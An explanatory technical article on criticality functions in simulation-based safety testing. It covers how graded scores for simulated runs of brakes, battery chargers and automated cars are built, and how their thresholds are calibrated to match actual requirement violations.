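# Criticality functions and thresholds in simulation-based safety testing

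## Safety requirements, simulated scenarios and the limits of pass or fail

In simulation-based safety testing, engineers run a computer model of a system under many conditions and check each time whether the system met its safety requirements. They use it for cars, aircraft, ships and industrial equipment, where the same tests on real hardware would cost too much or put people in danger. A criticality function turns the outcome of each simulated test into one bounded number, which rises as the system comes nearer to breaking a requirement, or breaks it by more. A threshold on that number should pick out exactly the tests in which the system broke a requirement. A pass or fail verdict is simpler, but engineers want more information than that, mainly because failures are rare.

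### The parts of a simulated test

In a simple example, a car with an automatic emergency brake drives towards a stationary obstacle in the road. The car and its brake are the *system under test*, the system whose behaviour engineers simulate and judge. A *requirement* is a condition that the system has to meet, here that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. The tests vary the car's speed, between 10 and 20 metres per second, and the grip of the road, given by a friction coefficient between 0.3 (snow) and 0.9 (dry asphalt). The *test space* is the set of all parameter combinations that the simulator can take, here all pairs of speed and grip within these ranges. A *run* is one simulation of the system at one point in that space, and the *simulation budget* is the number of runs that the testers can carry out. The *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a run passes or fails.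 For the brake, it compares the car's position at rest with the obstacle's position.

Suppose the brake engages 65 metres from the obstacle and uses all the available grip. A car travelling at speed v then needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car stops in 16 metres and passes with 49 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second and a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 68 metres and hits the obstacle. The failing points take up about 0.05% of the test space, all near the highest speed and the lowest grip, so testers who pick points uniformly at random will see roughly one collision in 2,000 runs.

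*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses "logical scenario" for a set of parameter ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, and "concrete scenario" for one exact choice, such as 15. A logical scenario corresponds to a test space and a concrete scenario to a point in it. Real test spaces are far larger than the brake's. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of scenarios an automated car may meet "virtually infinite", and developers commonly respond by restricting the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Events that unfold over time add further dimensions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a simulated car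 at a crossing, in which its sensor was disturbed with four error values at each of 23 moments. A single run therefore required 92 numbers, in addition to the starting positions and speeds.

The brake is also untypical because anyone can solve its formula for the failing corner without running a simulation. Most systems that engineers test in simulation are black boxes, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define as systems whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Examples include large neural networks and equipment whose maker keeps the design secret. Testers can only choose the inputs of such a system and observe its outputs. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish testing, which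 covers a finite selection of points, from verification, which proves that the system meets its requirements at every point. Verification gives the stronger result, but it scales badly to complete vehicles or ships. Testers therefore have to decide which points to simulate.

### How many runs a verdict needs

Testers who have only an oracle can draw N points at random, according to how often each would occur in real use, and count the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation, and its estimate of the failure probability p is the number of failures divided by N. A short calculation gives the accuracy of the estimate. Let each run have the value 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. This value has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so its average over N independent runs has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation of that average divided by its mean:

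√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

The last step holds because 1 − p is close to 1 when failures are rare. A relative error of 10% requires pN = 100, so N = 100/p. For p = 0.0001, that is a million runs. *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation* (Grujic, Henning and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure for a probability of this order.

The precision of the estimate depends on the expected number of failures, pN, which is about 100 in the million runs. A failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs for the same precision, and as Ridder and Tuffin point out, the number grows without limit as p approaches zero. Grujic and colleagues put the failure probability of a well-engineered system at one in a million or less, which requires at least a hundred million runs by the same formula. A 10% error is not a strict requirement, because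 it is one standard deviation and about a third of all such experiments would miss by more. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% requires 3.8 million runs at p = 0.0001, by the formula Tuffin gives in *Rare event simulation*.

Whether so many runs are practical depends on the simulator's speed. Wang and colleagues had a fast simulator and used a computer cluster to count collisions at their crossing over three weeks. In the scenario where the other car comes from the same road as the car under test, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. By the formula, the relative error of that rate is about 3%. By contrast, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, mention a class of models that take hours for one simulation. At one hour each, a million runs would take a single computer 114 years.

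With too few samples, a simulation usually produces no failures, so it can't show how small the failure probability p is. Tabarraei (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability*, simulated an elastic bar of random stiffness and thickness that fails if its loaded end moves too far, with a probability of about 15 in a million. In 29 of 30 repeats with 4,000 samples each, there were no failures and the estimate was zero. With 256,000 samples, every repeat contained at least one failure, but the average was only 3.7, which leaves a relative error of about one half.

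If the probability of failure per run, p, were 0.0001, the chance of 30,000 passes in a row would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%, so a record of that length is fair evidence that p is lower. But the record doesn't indicate where in the test space a failure might lie, so the testers are no better able to choose the next point than they were at the start.

### What a graded score adds

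The emergency brake passes at 15 metres per second on a grip of 0.7, with 49 metres to spare, and at 20 metres per second on a grip of 0.32, with 1.3 metres to spare. A pass-or-fail oracle doesn't distinguish these runs. Testers who record the remaining distance can rank them, see that the distance shrinks as speed rises and grip falls, and choose their next test points in that direction. They can then reach, in a handful of runs, a combination of high speed and low grip that random sampling hits once in 2,000 attempts.

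Software testers call the same difficulty in program code the flag problem. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives a simple example, a condition that holds only if x equals y + 10. A true-or-false result doesn't help the search find a better x, whereas the distance |x − (y + 10)| shrinks as x approaches the right value. Without such a distance, the search faces what *SHIFT* (2026) calls a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, which is flat almost everywhere, with one narrow region that leads to the solution. The problem is common in practice. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) traces most of the flat regions in its sample of programs to true-or-false flags and checks for missing values.

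An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a measure of how much a graded score can help in the search for collisions. They scored each run at the crossing by the smallest distance between the two cars, with zero for a collision. A diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples of a chosen kind, proposed sensor errors, and they repeatedly retrained it on the runs with the smallest distances. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, 21% of its proposals in the same-road scenario ended in a collision, about 150,000 times the rate among random draws. The gain was much smaller when the other car came from the opposite side, where the rate rose from 0.08% to 0.5%. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that also searches for smaller distances, produced no collisions in the same-road scenario. A graded score therefore makes a directed search possible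 but does not guarantee that the search will find collisions, and the experiment does not separate the score's contribution from the neural network's.

### Three tasks for a score

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Sitorus and colleagues, who test the collision avoidance of ships against simulated hostile traffic, use the same division. In the exact statement of these tasks, x is a point in the test space, F is the set of points at which the system breaks a requirement, and f(x) is the probability density of x in real use.

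*Falsification*, or finding a failure, means finding any x in F. It needs no probabilities, and one failing run is enough. Khandait and colleagues report on a yearly competition in which eight tools look for inputs that break requirements such as "the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds" or "the aircraft stays above the ground for 15 seconds". The tools typically measure how close each input comes to a violation, use this to guide the search, and stop when they find a violation. The organisers then check whether each submitted input breaks the requirement.

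A counterexample found in this way may be very unlikely in practice. *Most-likely failure analysis* searches for the x in F with the largest f(x), so that engineers can first address the failures that drivers or operators are most likely to meet. For the brake, suppose that all speeds are equally common and that slipperier roads are rarer. The most likely failure is then at 20 metres per second with a grip just under 0.314, at the edge of the failing corner. Corso and colleagues describe a score for this task that measures safety among passing runs, which guides the search into F, and likelihood among failing runs.

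*Failure probability estimation* estimates p, the probability that an x drawn from f falls in F. Corso and colleagues consider it important for acceptance and certification, because for many systems nobody can rule out failure altogether. The value of p depends on f as much as on the system. One collision in 2,000 is the right figure for the brake only if every speed and grip is equally common, and it would be much too high in a country without snow. A graded score helps by showing where failures are likely, so that testers can sample that region more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, or approach it through a series of score levels that are easier to reach.

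Success at one task does not carry over to the others. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification methods usually cover only a limited portion of the failures, so a long list of counterexamples does not provide an estimate of p. A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab list as an open problem how confident one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. The calculation with 30,000 clean runs does not apply here because it assumes independent draws from f, which a directed search does not make.

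Several fields use graded scores like this under different names. Software testers call them fitness functions, structural engineers call them limit-state functions, and researchers in automated driving call them criticality metrics. Researchers who write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, call the score robustness. Robustness and limit-state functions fall below zero when the system fails, whereas the criticality function that Grujic and colleagues built for a battery charging system takes high values when the system fails.

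## What a criticality function is and how one is built

Grujic and colleagues define a criticality function κ as one that gives every point x of the test space a number κ(x). The user of their method supplies this function, which must be bounded and deterministic, and its value must reflect how far the system breaks its requirements. The user also chooses a criticality threshold c, and the runs with κ(x) ≥ c should be exactly those that violate at least one requirement.

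κ is a function of x, but calculating each value κ(x) requires one simulation. A simulator runs the system at x, a monitor measures quantities such as a temperature or a distance, and a formula converts the measurements into a score. The user writes the formula and so knows it exactly, but how κ varies across the test space also depends on the system.

### What each condition is for

The score has to be numerical because a search for critical runs compares scores. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that an optimisation algorithm needs at least a partial order on the values it works with, so it cannot use unordered category labels. Some algorithms also do arithmetic on the scores. Deterministic Optimistic Optimization, one of the methods that Grujic and colleagues tried, divides the test space into cells and adds to each cell's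 score an allowance for how much higher κ might be elsewhere in the cell. Grades such as "low", "medium" and "high" are ordered, but an algorithm cannot add an allowance to them.

A *bounded* score has a lowest and a highest possible value. Bounds rule out infinite scores, which matters for methods that average scores over a region, because one infinite score would make the average infinite whatever the other runs scored. Bounds also limit how much two scores can differ, and Grujic and colleagues used that maximum difference to set a parameter of their search. The range does not have to be 0 to 1. *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the battery study, first tries its method on a mathematical test function with a maximum of about 106.8, using thresholds of 60, 100 and 106.5.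 Any score κ between a and b can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 with (κ − a)/(b − a), which ranks the runs in the same order.

If κ is *deterministic*, two runs at the same point get the same score. Otherwise, a point could lie above the threshold in one run and below it in the next, and there would be no fixed set of critical points to look for. Many simulators are not deterministic. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites an empirical study of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes. The system under test can also cause flakiness. One system in that paper assigns lifts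 to passengers with a genetic algorithm, a randomised search, so it may send different lifts on identical inputs even though its simulator is deterministic.

Testers can restore determinism, but each method has a drawback. In a simulated braking test, Henning-Günther and colleagues gave the car's controller exact positions instead of simulated radar readings, because radar noise would have made the runs unrepeatable. Their scores therefore don't account for sensor error. Fixing the random seed keeps the noise but tests only one draw of it per point. In their simulated crossing, Wang and colleagues made the sensor errors parameters of the test space, which kept both the noise and the determinism but made the space much larger. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test on several simulators and prioritizing the outcomes on which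 they agree.

The function also needs *a value at every point*, but some runs may have no natural measurement. A battery that never finishes charging, for example, has no charging time. If the monitor returned nothing for such runs, the search would have gaps where the system behaves worst. The user therefore has to decide in advance what score an unfinished run gets.

A function that is 1 when the system breaks a requirement and 0 otherwise meets all these conditions, and a threshold of 1 picks out the violations exactly. It is the pass-or-fail oracle written as a number, so all violations get the same score, as do all passes. Only the further condition that κ *reflect the degree of violation* rules it out. Grujic and colleagues ask only that the score "correlate loosely" with that degree. One workable reading is that a worse measurement never lowers the score if all other measurements stay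 the same. This leaves much open, including how steeply the score rises and how a degree of overheating compares with an hour of delay.

### The battery charging system

The system that Grujic and colleagues tested is a computer model of an automotive battery and the equipment that charges it. It has four components:

- The battery model tracks the state of charge, the temperature and the voltage.
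- The charging approval function starts and stops charging. It stops for good when the battery is 95% full, and pauses when the temperature or voltage leaves its permitted range.
- The charging management function decides which current to request.
- The charging station delivers the requested current or the maximum available current, whichever is smaller.

The management function has four modes. When the battery is colder than 5 °C, it requests 30 amperes to warm it. Between 5 and 40 °C, with a state of charge between 5% and 85%, it requests all the current available. In other conditions it requests a slow charge of 20 amperes, and during a pause it requests no current.

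The ambient temperature (−5 to 40 °C) and the maximum available current (10 to 100 amperes) are external inputs that stay constant during a run. The test space is the rectangle of all pairs of these values. Everywhere in this space, the system must charge the battery within 7.2 hours and keep it no hotter than 51 °C.

The requirements pull in opposite directions. The model adds up the current over time to get the charge, so at a constant current, half the current takes twice as long. The temperature T of the battery follows the equation

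m·c·dT/dt = R·I² + A·h·(T_amb − T)

where m·c is the battery's heat capacity, R its internal resistance, I the charging current, A·h the rate of heat exchange with the surroundings and T_amb the ambient temperature. Heating grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts it to a quarter. Cooling depends on how much warmer the battery is than the air, and on a hot day the difference is small. A pause lets the battery cool but makes charging take longer, so the protection against overheating can itself lead to a violation of the time limit.

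### Scoring a charging run

Grujic and colleagues gave each requirement its own component score between 0 and 1, which rises in a straight line with the measured quantity. For the charging time t and the battery temperature T, the scores are

κ_time = min{t / 9 h, 1}

κ_temp = min{(T + 5 °C) / 68.75 °C, 1}

The time score is 0 at zero hours and reaches 1 at nine hours. The temperature score is 0 at −5 °C, which the study takes as the lowest temperature the battery can reach, and 1 at 63.75 °C, which is 68.75 degrees higher. The criticality score of the run is the larger of the two:

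κ(x) = max{κ_time, κ_temp}

The study prefers the maximum to a weighted sum so that an uncritical component cannot dilute a highly critical one. The threshold is c = 0.8. Three invented runs show how the formulas work:

| Run | Charging time | Highest temperature | κ_time | κ_temp | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 h | 40 °C | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| B | 7.9 h | 38 °C | 0.878 | 0.625 | 0.878 |
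| C | 4 h | 55 °C | 0.444 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Run A meets both requirements and stays below the threshold. Run B is 0.7 hours too slow and run C is 4 degrees too hot. Both count as critical, with almost the same score. An hour of charging adds 1/9 to the time score and a degree adds 1/68.75 to the temperature score, so an hour counts as much as about 7.6 degrees in this κ. This ratio follows from the values at which the two scores reach 0 and 1, and nobody chose it deliberately.

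If the battery is not full after nine hours of simulated time, the simulation stops and the run scores 1. This gives κ a value at every point of the test space. It also fits the time formula, which has reached 1 by then, but a charge that would have taken nine and a half hours gets the same score as one that would never have ended.

In practice, the κ used by Grujic and colleagues ranges from 0.36 to 1. Each run starts with the battery at 20 °C, and the monitor reports the highest score during the run, so no run can score less than 25/68.75, or 0.36. They found this value in the mildest part of the test space.

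### Where the values of 9 hours and 63.75 °C come from

In the study, a value is "fatal", meaning unacceptable and to be avoided in any case, if it brings a component score to 1. The two fatal values are 9 and 63.75. The authors calculated them by dividing the limits, 7.2 and 51, by the threshold, which they had already fixed at 0.8. They didn't use any data on the temperature at which battery cells take damage.

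Dividing the limit by 0.8 has a clear meaning for the charging time, because zero hours is a true zero and nine hours is 25% over the limit. For the temperature, the result depends on the unit. Dividing the limit of 51 °C by 0.8 gives 63.75 °C, but the same calculation gives 132 °C when done in kelvin and about 68 °C when done in degrees Fahrenheit. A temperature score of 1 therefore marks a point 12.75 °C above the limit and has no further physical meaning. The temperature score also starts at −5 °C rather than zero, so the limit scores 0.815 instead of 0.8.

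A user who wants the top of the scale to be meaningful would need to take the fatal value from another source, such as the cell manufacturer's data on when damage begins. The fatal temperature might then be close to the limit or far above it, and the slope of the score would change accordingly.

### A general recipe

The same construction works for any requirement that sets a limit on a measurable quantity:

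1. Choose the quantity q that the requirement limits, and make sure that the monitor can measure it in every run.
2. Write down the limit, with its unit.
3. Choose a floor value q₀, which will score 0. It should be a value at which there is no reason for concern.
4. Choose a fatal value q₁ beyond the limit, which will score 1.
5. Scale linearly between them: (q − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀).
6. Cap the result at 0 and at 1.

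As a single formula, the component score is

s(q) = min{max{(q − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀), 0}, 1}

The battery formulas have no cap at 0 because neither quantity is supposed to go below its floor value. A floor value of 20 °C would use more of the scale, but a battery that cooled below 20 °C on a winter day would then get a negative score unless the formula had a cap.

The formula also covers quantities that are dangerous when small, since the fatal value may be lower than the floor value. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tested simulated cars that had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and within one metre of the lane centre. If a user sets the floor value for the gap at 100 metres and the fatal value at 0, the 20-metre limit scores (20 − 100)/(0 − 100) = 0.8, and a run in which the gap shrinks to 25 metres scores 0.75.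 With a floor value of 0 and a fatal value of 1.25 metres for the lane deviation, the one-metre limit also scores 0.8, and a deviation of 0.9 metres scores 0.72. The requirement margins in these runs, 5 metres and 0.1 metres, are hard to compare, whereas the scores are on the same scale, although the comparison depends on how well the user chose the two floor values and two fatal values.

Linear scaling is the simplest choice, but any rising curve meets the definition. For a single requirement, changing the curve leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged, apart from ties at the caps. With several requirements, changing one curve can change which component is largest, and therefore the ranking.

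In their braking test, Henning-Günther and colleagues took the steps in a different order. A car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, which suddenly brakes. The controller aims for a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and the measured quantity is the largest shortfall, in metres, between the target distance and the actual distance. They divided the shortfall by 15 metres because no run had a larger one, and chose a threshold of 0.85. These choices determine the limit, so a run is critical if the car comes at least 12.75 metres closer than intended. At 20 metres per second the target distance is 30 metres, so a critical run can still leave about 17 metres between the cars.

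Taking the fatal value from the largest observation ensures that the scores fill the scale, but the user has to run simulations before the scale exists, and the bound depends on the runs made so far. The braking formula has no cap, so a different test space, such as one with weaker brakes, could produce scores above 1. Henning-Günther and colleagues call the design of a criticality function "very difficult in practice" and leave the proper values to manufacturers and authorities, who would have to derive them from the safety requirements.

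### How it differs from related notions

*A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, by Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, defines a *metric* as a formula that produces a number and a *criterion* as a comparison of that number with a threshold value or an evaluation scale. The criticality function is a metric, and "κ ≥ c" is a criterion. If the threshold is right, the criterion gives the same verdicts as the test oracle, but nobody can recover a score of 0.655 from the verdict "pass".

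**Hazard severity rating.** Before any test, engineers who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rate the harm that a type of hazardous event could cause, from no injuries to fatal ones. A criticality score measures how far a particular run was from a limit, regardless of how much harm lies beyond it. A nine-hour charge and a battery at 64 °C both score 1, although the slow charge may only annoy the driver.

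**Criticality metric for traffic scenes.** Researchers in automated driving use the same word, and often the same letter κ, for something broader. Westhofen and colleagues understand criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Their basic metric takes a traffic scene and a moment in time, and returns a value on a scale that may include infinity. The best-known example is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if they moved as predicted. It works well when one car follows another, but at junctions it is often infinite, because the simple prediction rarely puts both vehicles in the same place at once.

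Time-to-collision is a prediction made during a scene, whereas the battery score is calculated from what the simulated battery did. Time-to-collision is also unbounded and has no built-in requirement. A user could bound it, for example with 1/(1 + time-to-collision in seconds), which is 0 when no collision is predicted and 1 at contact. Someone would still have to decide which value counts as violating a requirement. Westhofen and colleagues treat such target values separately and note that they can differ between human drivers and automated vehicles.

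*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines criticality by comparing test cases rather than scoring runs. Given two cases on the same road layout, one is more critical if every manoeuvre that is safe in it is also safe in the other, but not vice versa. This gives a partial order, so some cases can't be compared. For example, a case that the car can survive only by braking is neither more nor less critical than one that it can survive only by keeping its speed.

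This order describes the test and is the same for every autopilot, while κ depends on what the system under test did. A good autopilot can therefore score lower on a hard test than a poor one does on an easy test. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a hard test did not guarantee passing all easier ones, so testers could not simply skip the easy tests.

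### Definitions in current use

Henning-Günther and colleagues (2025) still use almost the same definition as the battery study, in which the function is deterministic and bounded and the user sets the threshold. They leave noisy systems and multiple requirements to future work. Other recent papers differ mainly in whether the score is bounded and what it applies to.

Bombarda and colleagues measure criticality as a signed distance from violation. The value is positive if a run meets all its requirements and negative if it breaks at least one, so smaller values are more critical. The threshold is always zero, so nobody has to calibrate it, but the values keep the scale of the requirement. When the researchers looked for groups of cars that behaved alike, they had to try tolerances of up to 35 for the gap to the vehicle in front but only up to 3 for the lane deviation.

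*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) also uses a signed value, called the satisfaction degree, and takes it at the worst moment of a run. In one example, the requirement has the form "if this condition holds, that signal must stay below 4650". At the worst moment the signal is 114.86 over the limit, but the satisfaction degree is only −3.69, because the condition holds by a margin of 3.69 and there would be no violation if it did not hold. A signed distance therefore measures the smallest change that would remove the violation, which may have little to do with the size of the excess.

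*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticality function on collisions instead of a list of requirements. If the two vehicles don't collide, criticality is minus the smallest distance between them. If they do, it is half their relative speed at impact. A near miss at 2 metres gets −2, and a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second gets 5. The function separates collisions from near misses and grades both, but negative values are in metres and positive values are in metres per second, so a one-unit difference means something different above and below zero. The function also has no fixed bounds.

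In *CCFM* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic scenarios, the "Criticality Score" rates a method for generating scenarios rather than a single run. It combines the share of simulations that end in a collision with the average speed at impact, each divided by a maximum value. A high score means the method is good at causing severe crashes.

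## Setting the threshold so that it marks actual violations

A run should belong to the critical event, the set of runs with κ(x) ≥ c, if and only if the system violates at least one requirement in that run. This *coincidence condition* makes two claims:

- No missed violation: every run that violates a requirement scores at least c.
- No false alarm: every run that scores at least c violates a requirement.

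A user has to check both that κ misses no violations and that it raises no false alarms, because a κ that is always 1 meets the first condition and a κ that is always 0 meets the second.

A missed violation is recorded as a pass, so nobody looks at the run again, the defect stays in the system, and any failure probability that testers calculate from the scores is too low. A false alarm mostly wastes effort, because engineers investigate a run in which the system behaved correctly and may change a design that had no fault. False alarms also distort probabilities, because violations are so rare. Suppose that one run in 100,000 violates a requirement, and that a badly set threshold also flags the one run in 10,000 that stays just within the limit. The critical event is then eleven times as probable as a violation, and ten out of eleven alarms are false. The number of critical runs doesn't reveal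 such errors, because a threshold that misses ten violations and flags ten compliant runs still gives the correct total.

The coincidence condition allows neither missed critical scenarios nor false alarms, but which error matters more depends on the use. Westhofen and colleagues compare the set of scenarios that are actually critical with the set that a metric flags. In their example, a user searching a database of motorway scenarios for the critical ones needs the metric to miss few of them. A team that examines every flagged run by hand will worry more about false alarms.

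### The calibration rule

For a single requirement, only one point on the scale has to be right. Between the floor value q₀ and the fatal value q₁, the component score (q − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀) rises steadily as the measurement q gets worse. If the limit L scores exactly c, every worse value scores more than c and every better value scores less. Setting the score of the limit equal to c and solving for the fatal value gives the calibration rule:

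(L − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀) = c

q₁ = q₀ + (L − q₀)/c

The distance from the floor value to the fatal value must be 1/c times the distance from the floor value to the limit, or 1.25 times when c = 0.8. The rule also holds for quantities that are dangerous when small.

The threshold must lie strictly between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the limit and the fatal value coincide, so all violations get the same score. If κ is the maximum of several component scores, it reaches c as soon as one of them does, so calibrating every component to the same c is enough. Other aggregation rules need a separate check.

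### Checking the battery function

Grujic and colleagues state the coincidence condition for their battery function but do not report checking it. Their formulas are enough to check it without simulation. For the charging time, the rule gives 0 + 7.2/0.8 = 9 hours, which matches the fatal value in the study. For the temperature, it gives −5 + 56/0.8 = 65 °C, but the study's value is 63.75 °C.

| | Charging time | Temperature, as published | Temperature, recalibrated |
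|---|---|---|---|
| Floor value | 0 h | −5 °C | −5 °C |
| Limit | 7.2 h | 51 °C | 51 °C |
| Fatal value | 9 h | 63.75 °C | 65 °C |
| Score at the limit | 0.8 | 0.8145 | 0.8 |
| Value that scores 0.8 | 7.2 h | 50 °C | 51 °C |

With the published formula, the score reaches 0.8 at 50 °C. A run in which the battery peaks at 50.6 °C and charges in time meets both requirements but counts as critical. The function therefore produces false alarms in a one-degree band but misses no violations.

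The error comes from dividing the limit by 0.8 directly, which scales its distance from zero instead of its distance from the floor value. This shortcut moves the threshold from L to L + (1 − c)·q₀. A floor value of −5 °C moves it down one degree, which is the safer direction. A floor value of 20 °C would move it up four degrees, so the function would miss every violation between 51 and 55 °C. The calibration rule avoids this shift and gives the same fatal temperature in degrees Celsius, degrees Fahrenheit and kelvin.

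Setting the fatal value to 65 °C corrects the function. Keeping the published 63.75 °C also works if the user sets the floor value to 0 °C and the score to 0 for colder batteries. Raising the common threshold to 0.8145 would not work, because the charging time reaches that score only at 7.33 hours, so κ would miss overruns of up to almost eight minutes.

The error's effect on the results is unclear because the study does not list the peak temperatures of the runs it counted as critical. On average, 29.4 of 4,000 randomly drawn runs counted as critical, and some may have been compliant. The error matters little for a search that stays where κ is close to 1, as Deterministic Optimistic Optimization did, but it matters more for a search meant to trace the edge of the critical region, because the error places that edge slightly too far out.

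A smaller mismatch occurs exactly at the limit. The charging time "must not exceed" 7.2 hours, so a charge of exactly 7.2 hours is allowed. But it scores 0.8, which equals the threshold, and the critical event includes scores equal to the threshold. A run can end exactly on the limit because the simulated components exchange data once per simulated second and 7.2 hours is exactly 25,920 seconds. For a quantity that varies continuously, an exact tie would have probability zero. The strict condition κ > c fits requirements of the form "must not exceed", and κ ≥ c fits "must stay below". Even with the right condition, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can put a score that should equal the threshold slightly above or below it.

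### Why 0.8, and what another value would change

Grujic and colleagues chose 0.8 to leave enough room above the threshold to distinguish a run that only just violates a requirement from one that reaches a fatal value. Once the floor value and the limit are given, the calibration rule shows how much room each threshold leaves:

| Threshold c | Fatal charging time | Fatal temperature |
|---|---|---|
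| 0.5 | 14.4 h | 107 °C |
| 0.8 | 9 h | 65 °C |
| 0.95 | 7.6 h | 53.9 °C |

With c = 0.95, a battery at 54 °C and one at 80 °C both score 1. With c = 0.5, the scale covers far worse violations, but the simulator would have to continue for 14.4 hours to use the extra range, and each degree would change the score by 1/112 instead of 1/70. All three thresholds give the same verdicts. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the system may be "80% dangerous", and a user cannot compare the safety of two systems by comparing their thresholds.

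In all three rows the fatal value follows from c. Suppose instead that data on cell damage put the fatal temperature at 60 °C. A single straight line from −5 °C to 60 °C gives the limit a score of 56/65 = 0.86, while the limit for the charging time still scores 0.8, so no common threshold fits both requirements. A score made of two straight pieces solves this. One piece runs from the floor value to the limit and the other from the limit to the fatal value:

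s(q) = c·(q − q₀)/(L − q₀) up to the limit

s(q) = c + (1 − c)·(q − L)/(q₁ − L) from the limit to the fatal value

The limit now scores c for any choice of c. With c = 0.8, the temperature score rises by 0.014 per degree up to 51 °C and by 0.022 per degree above it, so a battery at 55.5 °C scores 0.9. The floor value, the limit and the fatal value can all keep their physical meaning, and c is only a convention for the limit's position on the scale.

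The threshold c can be chosen freely only until the formulas are in place. After that, changing c alone changes the requirements. For example, if a user raises c from 0.8 to 0.85 without adjusting the recalibrated formulas, the function tolerates 7.65 hours and 54.5 °C.

### Limits that change during a run

The battery limits are constants, but many requirements set a limit that depends on the situation. The distance that a car must keep from the car in front grows with its speed. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose a template for such cases:

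min(d(t) − safeDist(t))

Here d(t) is the gap at time t, and safeDist(t) is the distance required then, which testers can take from a formal model of safe driving. The requirement margin is d(t) − safeDist(t), and the template takes its smallest value during the run. If this minimum is zero or more, the car kept the required distance throughout, and if it is negative, its size is the car's largest shortfall in metres.

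Two hypothetical runs show why the gap alone is not enough. Suppose the required distance is the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

| Run | Speed | Required distance | Smallest gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 m/s | 15 m | 18 m | +3 m |
| Motorway | 30 m/s | 45 m | 40 m | −5 m |

The town run is compliant even though its gap is smaller. No fixed threshold on the gap classifies both runs correctly, because any threshold that flags the motorway run at 40 metres also flags the town run at 18 metres. A search for the smallest gap would also move towards slow traffic and away from the violations.

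The required gap has to be subtracted from the actual gap at every moment, before the minimum is taken. A car might approach slower traffic at 30 metres per second with a gap of 44 metres, one metre less than it needs, and then slow to 12 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, two metres more than it needs. Checking the margin only when the gap is smallest would miss the violation, because the car is compliant again by then.

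The margin has no fixed bounds, but the calibration rule can turn it into a component score. Let q be the shortfall, which is the margin with its sign reversed, so that the limit is always 0. If a margin of 40 metres gives no reason for concern, the floor value is −40, and with c = 0.8 the fatal value is −40 + 40/0.8 = 10 metres. The town run then scores 0.74 and the motorway run 0.9. The shortcut that Grujic and colleagues used, dividing the limit by 0.8, would not work here because the limit is 0, so the fatal value would also be 0. The function would then flag every car with less than 8 metres to spare, including the one in town.

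### Cut-offs from traffic research

The threshold for the battery follows from two written limits. In automated driving, testers often adopt an established metric together with its customary cut-off, most commonly time-to-collision. Westhofen and colleagues note that researchers designed such metrics to analyse how human drivers behave, well before anyone needed to judge automated vehicles.

There is no single customary threshold for time-to-collision. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, report that thresholds between 1 and 4 seconds are in use, and count time spent below 3 seconds as risky in their own simulations. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, used a cut-off of 5 seconds to pick out severe lane changes from traffic recordings. They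 chose this high value to include conflicts that drivers had resolved early. One of the driver models they examine brakes hard only when the time-to-collision is 2 seconds or less. Each value may suit its purpose, but none is the limit of a safety requirement.

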